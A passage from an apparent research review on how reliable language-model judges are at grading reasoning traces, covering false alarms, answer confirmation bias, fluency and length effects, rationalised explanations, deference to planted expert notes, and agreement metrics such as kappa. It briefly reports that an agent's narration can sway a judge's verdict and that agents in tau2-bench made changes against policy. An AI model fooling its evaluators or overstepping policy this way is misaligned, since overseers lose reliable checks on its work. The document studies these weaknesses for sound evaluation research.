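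False alarms matter even more for whole solutions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 solutions contain an error like these. At the rates in the table, o4-mini would flag 188 of the 200 flawed solutions and 323 of the 800 sound ones. Only 37% of its flags would be on solutions that contain an error, and only 27% would point to the right step. Someone who knew only the 94.2% detection rate would expect nearly every flag to be right. Knowing both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate lets an analyst correct the total number of flagged solutions, but not tell which flags are wrong.

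The task design may cause some of the false alarms. The prompts that Mittal and Arike print for these two tasks include the steps but not the problem, so a correct step that takes a number from the problem, such as "The first 100 mugs sell at $5", could look unsupported. The PRM800K labels also record whether a step is correct and useful, which isn't quite the same as whether it follows from the earlier steps. Repeating the test with the problem in the prompt would show how much its absence matters.

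When the judges reported an error in an altered solution, between 76% and 81% of their reports were within two steps of the altered step, and on average they pointed too early. This accuracy may be enough to direct a human reader to the right passage, but not to count error types automatically. The altered steps that o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139), so errors stated in words seem harder for it to find.

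GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, and each task used only one prompt, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to newer judges. But GPT-5.5 still raised false alarms, rejecting 21% of the valid proofs that Kong and colleagues gave it.

### Missing steps

An argument can also be faulty because of what it leaves out. Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps from the same 450 solutions and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. Deleting 70% removes 6 steps from a typical 13-step solution, but the judges still gave average scores of 2.91 to 3.29, where 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. Their scores also correlated only weakly with the reference scores for completeness (the highest rank correlation was 0.33).

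But the reference scores are a weak standard because they came from GPT-4.1, one of the three judges. It used the same rubric but also saw the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. With this help, it gave an average of 2.17 at 70% deletion, compared with 2.95 without it. GPT-4.1 therefore scores more generously when it doesn't know what is missing, but 2.17 may not be the right score either, since a list of deletions could make a judge too harsh. Measuring how much the judges overrate incomplete solutions would require human scores.

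*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) describes a simpler test. Four small judges, the largest with 26 billion parameters, read worked solutions to school mathematics problems and assessed whether the answer followed. When Madiraju deleted a required computational step, the judges still passed the solution 78% to 99% of the time. They rejected at most 3.3% of the intact solutions.

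Madiraju defends the judges on the grounds that they had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there, and a reader can often work out a missing step from the others. If someone deleted the multiplication from a correct version of the mug solution but left the product, few teachers would call the answer unsupported. The high pass rates therefore show that these judges are insensitive to omissions, not that they accept invalid reasoning. One of the judges also answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items in one condition, so its results are weak evidence about omissions in particular. The largest judge was more discriminating. It rejected 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of intact ones, so additions that don't belong seem easier to notice than omissions.

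A more specific prompt may help judges find errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), detection of seeded omissions ranged from 31% to 90% across three prompts. One asked generally about errors, another defined omission among other error types, and the last told the judge to check for a missing premise. A developer who already suspects missing steps can therefore ask the judge about them, but a general search for errors may overlook them.

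### Do results on seeded errors carry over to natural ones?

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were judges in both C²-Faith, which uses seeded errors, and Hard2Verify, which uses natural ones, and both did much better on the seeded errors. GPT-4.1 named the exact step for 57.6% of the seeded errors but only about 12% of the natural ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 68.0% and about 42%. Wang and colleagues found the reverse. DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of the natural errors in grade-school mathematics but only 44.9% of the errors seeded in medical reasoning, where it also accepted only a third of the correct traces. The other three models they tested also did worse on the medical traces.

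Neither comparison isolates the effect of seeding. In each, judges did better on the easier or more familiar subject, whether its errors were natural or seeded. A fair test would compare natural and seeded errors, matched for type and position, in the same model's solutions to the same problems.

Seeded errors could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. When Mittal and Arike replaced a step, the later steps still used the original result, so the altered step often conflicted with the steps after it as well as those before it. A natural error usually carries through to later steps. In the mug solution, the model misreads the price in step 5 and step 6 agrees with the misreading, so a judge can find the mistake only by checking the problem itself. This difference should make seeded errors easier to find. But experimenters can ask for subtle errors, while a weak model's own mistakes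 may be blatant.

Long traces raise a further difficulty, because reasoning models often try something, find that it is wrong and go back. ProcessBench contains little of this backtracking, since its solutions average only five to nine steps. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied long traces by Qwen3-8B on logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles. In one trace, the model considers two cases. At step 90, it derives a result that contradicts the assumption of the case it is working on, and at step 112 it correctly rejects that case. A process reward model flagged step 112 but not step 90.

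The paper's own method uses a language model to translate each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a case. An ordinary program then tracks which results and assumptions still apply, and checks each new step against them. Four annotators reviewed the steps that each method flagged as unsupported deductions, and confirmed 78% of this method's flags and 9% of the process reward model's.

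The process reward model was small and built for mathematics, so a strong general model might do much better. The annotators saw only steps that at least one method had flagged, so errors that every method missed don't count against any method. The program can check a step only because these puzzles have exact rules, which medical cases and legal arguments don't have.

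## Is the judge swayed by the final answer or by fluent writing?

A judge can catch many faulty solutions without assessing their reasoning. In the mug problem, it can calculate that the shop takes in $740, compare that with the solution's answer of $640, and report an error. But another solution could count 160 good mugs, multiply by $4, and add a $100 delivery fee that isn't in the problem. A judge that only compared answers would pass this solution because it also ends at $740.

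Most tests can't detect a judge that looks only at the final answer, because sound reasoning usually leads to a right answer and flawed reasoning to a wrong one. If the answer and the reasoning are both right or both wrong in 95 of 100 solutions, such a judge scores 95%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) calls ignoring flawed reasoning when the answer is right "fallacy oversight". Detecting it requires solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. C²-Faith has such solutions, because it inserted errors and left the rest of each solution intact, but it did not examine how the answer affected the verdict.

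### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of 1,001 solutions for this purpose, called VAIR (valid answer, invalid reasoning). They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws, always keeping the right answer:

- **Missing premise:** they removed a fact from the problem, so the solution relies on something the problem no longer says.
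- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** they deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** a language model rewrote the solution so that it asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.

The researchers checked every item by hand. Judges then graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Two control sets of 861 solutions, based on the same pool of problems, paired sound reasoning with right answers and flawed reasoning with wrong ones. Nine models did all the tasks, and 195 people did the same tasks on a smaller set of easier problems.

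| Task | 195 people | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or higher |
| Accept sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or higher |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or higher |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer (VAIR) | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

o1, a model from 2024, has the lowest VAIR score. The other eight models range from 51.6% for GPT-5 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, so the best judge still gave full marks to about one in six flawed solutions. A developer who looked only at the two control sets would have thought all nine models were excellent judges.

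A language model wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the judges may have caught them by recognising its style. To test this, Sun and colleagues generated 240 more wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

People's accuracy fell by only 6.3 percentage points from solving problems to grading VAIR solutions, while the models' accuracy fell much more. This doesn't make people better graders than the best models, because they also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, compared with under 10% for every model. Subtracting these false alarm rates from accuracy on VAIR solutions leaves about 58 points for people and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5, which also had harder problems to grade.

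The models caught most of the circular solutions. Many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing, where people were close to chance too. It is debatable how serious these two flaws are. As Madiraju argued, a reader can often fill in a deleted step. The grading instructions included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point, but for missing steps they had only a mention of "logical leaps" in the rubric. In one case that Sun and colleagues print, GPT-5.4 noticed that the steps were out of order and called this "not ideal", but gave full marks, which was more lenient than its instructions. The VAIR scores therefore don't separate flaws that a model missed from flaws that it noticed but didn't penalize, although both would go unlabeled in an error taxonomy.

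Training a model to score steps did not solve the problem. Three process reward models and a model that returns probabilities instead of text caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR flaws. Sun and colleagues suspect the training labels, which often measure a step's utility rather than its validity. A strong model that continues from a faulty step can repair a gap or a muddled order and still reach the right answer, so the step gets a good label.

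### Does the right answer cause the wrong verdict?

In one VAIR problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer must be 20 because 20 plus its double is 60, without showing how to get 20.

GPT 6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It called the named principles unnecessary, but wrote that the explanation was equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60, and hence *t* = 20. The student never wrote that equation but did express the same condition in words, so the judge's reading has some basis. It is still charitable, because the judge, not the student, derived 20 from the condition.

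Sun and colleagues call this pattern answer confirmation bias. When a judge can easily produce the right answer and finds it in the solution, it misses the faults in the steps or does not penalize them. Their paper offers three kinds of evidence.

Claude Haiku 5.5 read the reasoning that the judges wrote before grading. It labelled whether each judge solved the problem first or followed the solution step by step, and whether the judge missed the flaw, explained it away or penalised it. On VAIR problems, judges often solved the problem first and then missed the flaw or explained it away. They rarely explained the flaw away when the solution's final answer was wrong.

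This evidence comes from a judge reading traces, so it depends on the assumptions that the experiment calls into question. Sun and colleagues labelled 100 of the traces by hand and agreed with Haiku on 74% of labels. Haiku labelled 47 traces as solving first, compared with 38 by hand, so it overcounted the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts. For closed models, Haiku could read only a summary of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may not reflect the underlying computation, which is why they also examined the internals of four open models.

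A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal activations. Sun and colleagues trained one to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound, using sound solutions that the judge had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For one model, GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right on 89% of new examples of these two kinds. But it was right on less than half of the flawed solutions that the judge had accepted, so the model's activations for these solutions resembled those for sound ones.

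This result is weaker than it looks. In the training examples, the soundness of the reasoning always matched the judge's verdict, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead. It would then necessarily fail on flawed solutions that the judge accepted. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by also training a probe on all three groups, but that probe's results are hard to reconcile with each other. It stayed near chance on the accepted flawed solutions, yet in a breakdown by type of flaw it was right on 84% of the shuffled solutions, of which GPT-oss-20B had rejected only 23%. The breakdown suggests that the model's internal states reflected the disorder even when it accepted the solution.

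The most direct evidence comes from changing only the answer. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a judge had accepted and raised the final number by one, for example from $740 to $741, leaving the reasoning identical. They recorded the model's activations at the changed number, then inserted them while the model processed the original solution. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed to "incorrect", depending on the model. Changing the number in the text, without inserting activations, had a similar effect.

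The right answer was therefore one cause of the acceptances. But the flips don't show that the right answer kept the judges from finding the flaws, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected whatever its reasoning. In one example, the patched judge rejected a circular piece of algebra because a coefficient should have been 21, not 22, and its trace did not mention the circularity. A better test would be to ask the judge to name the first faulty step, once with the right answer and once with the altered one. The correct response would be the same both times, so any difference would show that the answer had affected the search for errors.

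### Plausible explanations and fluent writing

The reasoning can also influence the judge's verdict on the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers were correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table converts the published shares into the judges' error rates for wrong and right answers separately.

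| Judge | Accepts wrong answers: answer only | With reasoning | Rejects right answers: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the reasoning made the weak judge accept almost every answer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges use reasoning more selectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did catch many more wrong answers. But it also rejected nearly half of the right ones, perhaps because a weak model's reasoning contains errors even when its answer is correct. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more of the wrong answers.

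Easy questions can hide the effect. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's verdicts went from 75.2% correct to 94.6% once it saw the reasoning. This increase is weak evidence of better judging, because the model then accepted 99% of all answers, and accepting every one would have scored 94%.

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Tu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of fluency. But irrelevant facts also suggest that the model has malfunctioned, which is a fair reason to distrust its answer. The judges also had to give their verdicts without any reasoning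 of their own, which may have made them easier to sway.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges check answers to questions about images, keeping the answers fixed and varying only the explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given a plain explanation supporting the answer, and 28.6% when given a chain of thought. They also rejected fewer right answers, about 12% instead of 23.3%. The judges became more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the same shift in strictness that Zhou and colleagues produced by altering a judge's activations. Overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, so a developer tracking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

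Rhetoric added little to the effect of a plain explanation. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as plain explanations did. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation of a different answer made them much stricter. These judges seem to be swayed by specific support for the answer. Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although Cai and colleagues found that Luna was swayed on a second set of images.

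Style can still matter in other settings. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that compare two answers and return probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall.

Length can also sway a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small judges compare pairs of summaries and padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. When the judges gave a verdict directly, padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. Telling them to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised this to 9% to 14%. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to reward length, for instance by counting it as completeness. The study used summaries rather than reasoning traces and gives no confidence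 intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over.

For agents, according to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), changing only the agent's narration of its work can alter a judge's verdict.

### The reasons that judges give

A developer might hope to spot these influences by reading the explanations that judges usually give for their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether a judge's explanation stays the same when only an irrelevant cue changes. They had one model write two equivalent summaries of each document, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by a traditional program. They also swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges or removed them.

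Tapwal and colleagues then looked at the cases where the labels had not changed the verdict, and found that the explanations changed anyway. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's matched what the label would lead one to expect. For the other three judges, the share was 10% or less. They call this rationalisation, where the judge writes a plausible justification that does not reflect what determined its decision.

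They also report that explanations changed a lot overall, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These values are suspicious because, by the paper's formula, they correspond to cosine similarities between about −0.5 and −0.6. The explanations would then be close to opposite in meaning, which would be very unusual for two accounts of the same pair of summaries. The finding that explanations follow labels in some small judges is more believable than the size of the overall change.

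A cue can also change the verdict without appearing in the explanation. In *Value Leakage* (2026), graders chose among answers labeled with the names of different models, and the names substantially biased their choices. Another language model checked 1,500 outputs and found none that mentioned this influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise reports that judges' explanations often fail to reflect how they decided. Reading explanations is therefore a poor way to rule out a bias, and it is much better to change the suspected cue and compare the verdicts.

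### Remedies and their costs

**Hiding the answer** from the judge may not fully prevent answer confirmation. Sun and colleagues altered answers but did not hide them, so their experiments don't measure how much hiding would help. The judge could still solve the problem and compare its own intermediate results with those in the trace. The last steps also often reveal the answer, as in the mug problem, which anyone who reads "100 × 5 + 60 × 4" can finish. Hiding those steps too would prevent the judge from checking whether the reasoning yields the answer, which is half of what derivation validity means. In an agent's log, evidence of success or failure may be spread throughout the run.

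A developer can instead show the judge one step at a time, with only the steps before it, as in one of the C²-Faith tasks. This hides the final answer, but it also hides any later contradiction that would have exposed the error.

**Changing the instructions** helps some judges. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average. Telling them to solve the question before judging raised it by 13%. The effects varied by model, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse. Sun and colleagues, however, associate solving first with missed flaws in VAIR. Solving first may help when the answer is in doubt and hurt when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed.

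**A reference solution** gives the judge something to compare the steps with. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), official solutions reduced the average marking error of all five models tested, for example from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks for GPT-5.2. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared graders that had a reference solution and marking scheme with graders that had neither. The latter gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved proofs with polished presentation and fundamental errors, so a reference also seems to protect against fluent writing. A reference can also save money. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap judges matched the most capable ones at pass/fail grading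 when they had a reference, but trailed by about 10% without one.

But someone has to supply a correct reference. When the physics researchers supplied a false solution, the judges' marks shifted towards it, though the judges could still rank good answers above bad ones. A false problem statement can also mislead a judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes exercises that ask for a proof of something false. Judges rewarded invented arguments that reached the requested conclusion, and marked down solvers who correctly pointed out that the statement was wrong.

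Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge record evidence before it gives a verdict. The judge first writes notes with quotations, which it cannot edit, and then scores from the notes alone. They tested this by showing judges false labels and then revealing the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, while judges that wrote notes first did so in 5% to 22%. However, the judges that wrote notes also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which the direct judges almost never did. A tie was the right verdict on equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always calls a tie has few preferences that a label could change. The method also needs several prompts in sequence.

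**Checking claims against observable evidence** goes further, because the judge can test claims in the trace itself by running the code, querying the database or opening the files. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges such tools, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the run in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues classify most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge found the right evidence, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. That classification again comes from models reading the judges' traces.

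A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced one judge's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the cases where the note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues attribute about a third of such corrections to better investigation, so the warning probably prevents some useful rechecking as well as deference. The same trade-off could arise wherever one judge reviews another's finding, as in the three-judge procedure behind the LinAlg-Bench error counts. Saying that the note came from an earlier language-model judge weakened its influence but did not remove it.

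## What does it show when judges agree with each other or with people?

Researchers usually check a judge by having a person or a second model label a sample of the same traces, then reporting how often the two sets of labels match. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, checked their LinAlg-Bench tags this way.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. Rahman and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning and wanted to know why some improved so little on new problems. A judge labelled each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the trace justified the answer. Many of a Llama model's correct answers to mathematics problems came with traces that did not support them, and Rahman and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised the answers. To assess the judge's reliability,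 they compared its labels with those of other models. High agreement would suggest that the labels don't depend much on which model applies the rubric. It would not show that the Llama model had memorised anything, because a model can also work out an answer without writing down the steps.

### Kappa and shared blind spots

Two judges can agree often just because one label is common. If each passes 95% of solutions at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

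κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Kappa does not correct for mistakes that both judges make. Suppose two judges read 100 solutions to problems like the one about the mugs. Fifty are sound, 20 contain an arithmetic slip and 30 are based on a misread condition. Judge A flags only the 20 slips, while Judge B flags 19 of them and one sound solution. Neither flags any of the misreadings, perhaps because neither checks the solutions against the problem statement.

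The judges agree on 98 solutions, flagging 19 and passing 79. Each judge flags 20%, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.94. But both judges are wrong about the same 30 solutions, and Judge A's kappa with the true labels is only 0.40. An error taxonomy based on either judge would contain no misreadings, and a developer who saw the kappa of 0.94 would have little reason to doubt the taxonomy.

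Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore includes both the correlation between judges' errors and a panel's gain over a single judge in its definition of reliability. Shared errors are a realistic concern, since all nine models that graded the VAIR solutions did poorly when a step was missing.

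Kappa and raw agreement are also easy to compare wrongly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers or called a tie, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, but its kappa was 0.51. Kappa presumably includes the ties, which probably account for much of the difference. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, but chance can't explain a gap this large. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78.

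### One set of traces, three classifiers

In Young's March 2026 study of hints, the choice of classifier changed the conclusions. The 10,276 traces came from 12 open-weight models, in cases where the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. One classifier searched each trace for 38 phrase patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Another ran the same search, then passed the traces without a match to a panel of three judge models. The third was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

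The overall rates of acknowledgement, which ranged from about 70% to 83%, conceal larger differences between kinds of hint:

| Kind of hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
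| Information about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

Even where the rates are close, the two classifiers often disagree about individual traces. For hints about the grader, their rates differ by less than 3 points, but they labeled 543 of 2,829 traces differently.

The ranking of models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first for acknowledging hints according to the search plus panel (98.9%), but seventh according to Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, though with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Two papers could therefore name different models as the most faithful because they used different classifiers.

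In Young's example, the model mentions in its trace that the professor suggested B, then writes that it analysed the chemistry and also arrived at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but Sonnet does not, because the analysis is given as the reason for the answer. Sonnet's disagreements were systematic because it applied a stricter definition. For hints of this kind, it rejected 883 of the 1,978 traces that the search plus panel had accepted, but accepted only 2 of the 56 that the search plus panel had rejected.

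Either definition can be right, depending on the use. Any mention of the professor can be useful to someone monitoring a model for outside influences, but someone who wants to explain why the model chose B needs the trace to present the professor's opinion as a reason. Young had no human labels, but human labellers would also have had to choose between these definitions.

### Judges that agree with themselves

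Researchers sometimes test a judge's reliability by running it twice and checking whether its verdicts agree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares this agreement with evidence from outside the judge. The study used tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, follows a written policy and can change database records. The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. Im ran 2,160 episodes and had GPT-4.1-mini grade each transcript pass or fail twice.

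The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes, but matched the built-in scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the built-in scoring failed. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and the built-in scoring, barely better than chance. The judge passed about 96% of all episodes, so its two verdicts would nearly always have matched regardless of what it read.

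Built-in scoring can be wrong as well, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. They decided whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im also tested a simple state check, which compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The agreement figures in the table are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, and the judges in the table read full transcripts.

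| Evaluator | Agrees with people on the request | Catches wrong decisions about changes (of 53) | Fails fully correct episodes (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 51 | 40 |
| State check | 76.6% | 24 | 2 |
| Built-in scoring | 81.8% | 40 | 9 |

GPT-4.1-mini did little better than a rule that passes every episode. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but when it also received the policy document, it failed most of the episodes that people considered fully correct. It caught more errors largely by rejecting more overall, as did the judges whose strictness Zhou and colleagues altered.

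In 11 episodes, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against policy. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 when not given the policy. The rule-based state check caught all 11, but that was guaranteed because Im counted only episodes with a change that the task did not call for, which is what the check detects. The check cannot detect whether an expected change was correct, and it missed 25 episodes in which the agent got the content or timing wrong. Both the check and the built-in scoring use benchmark information that may not be available for a deployed agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on repeatability than for replacing judges with rules.

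Im cites two studies that found a similar pattern. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability and position bias, a preference for whichever answer appears in a particular place, in 16 judges. Their bias measure runs from 0 for no preference to 0.5 for a judge that always picks the same position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability (0.992) and a bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. No other judge combined a repeatability above 0.95 with a bias above 0.10, so consistent judges aren't usually this biased, but repeatability alone would not have identified these two. Repeatability was also likely to be high because Norman and colleagues ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

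*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge has to meet two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the property being judged, and it should change after a small edit that does. Repeating a judgment on identical text tests neither condition. A judge that passes everything meets the first condition but never the second. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first condition, the scores were 0.945 on the first and 0.319 on the second.

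### Are people a sound standard?

Agreement with people is usually more convincing than agreement between models, but people can also judge answers by the wrong features. Chen and colleagues found that predictors given only the surface form of answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by learning which answers look good. The voters may still have considered the content, since better answers may also look different.

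Two 2026 studies examined how people use traces. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked high-school graduates whether a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right. They chose people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and each condition had 25 people.

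| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which doesn't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better, though even there the increase for wrong answers is small for groups of this size. People's approval would still be a poor standard to measure a judge against, because those who saw a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When they rated the trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged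 only 55.8% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

In September, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Fifty participants looked for seeded errors and then chose their favourite format. The most popular, with 26% of the votes, showed a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. Participants using this format located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct traces. With an ordinary chain of thought, which received 22% of the votes, they located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct traces.

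Participants' preferences sometimes matched how well they found errors. A format that splits the problem into smaller ones also received 22% of the votes, and participants located 90.5% of its errors, though it had the highest false-alarm rate (20.8%). Each participant judged only one trace per format, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgments. Even so, the study suggests that ratings of how clear or useful a trace seems can't replace a test of whether people find its errors.

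Those traces had about four steps on average, whereas a reasoning model may write a hundred or more. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users about inspecting long traces and gave them a flawed one to diagnose. Some started by checking the plan, some went to key assumptions and results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several lost track of which conclusions depended on which premises when the model revised its earlier work. Participants checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Nine people are too few to show how common each habit is, but their answers suggest that people may label long traces differently because they read different parts closely or check the same claim against different sources.

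Experts avoid some of these problems, but a judge's agreement with them can be overestimated if researchers keep only the clearer cases, as in ProcessBench. The judge may agree with experts less often on the unclear cases that also occur in practice.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is much more informative when the labellers share a clear criterion and can check whether it is met. If two people separately multiply 14 by 12 and both reject 158 as the answer, they are very unlikely to have made the same mistake. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that judges can approximate human ratings where the criteria are well defined. Norman and colleagues' results are consistent with this. No judge's kappa exceeded 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but the best reached 0.875 on JudgeBench,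 where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Doing well on one kind of label didn't guarantee doing well on the other, as Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench.

Agreement between people also depends on the criterion. In Im's study, the same two annotators had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent handled the request correctly, but only 0.32 on whether it followed the policy. They realised they had no settled rule for an agent that broke the policy and then corrected itself, so they agreed to consider only the final state and independently relabelled policy compliance. Their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, so some of the earlier disagreement was about the definition rather than what had happened. Even with the new rule, they disagreed on about a quarter of the episodes.

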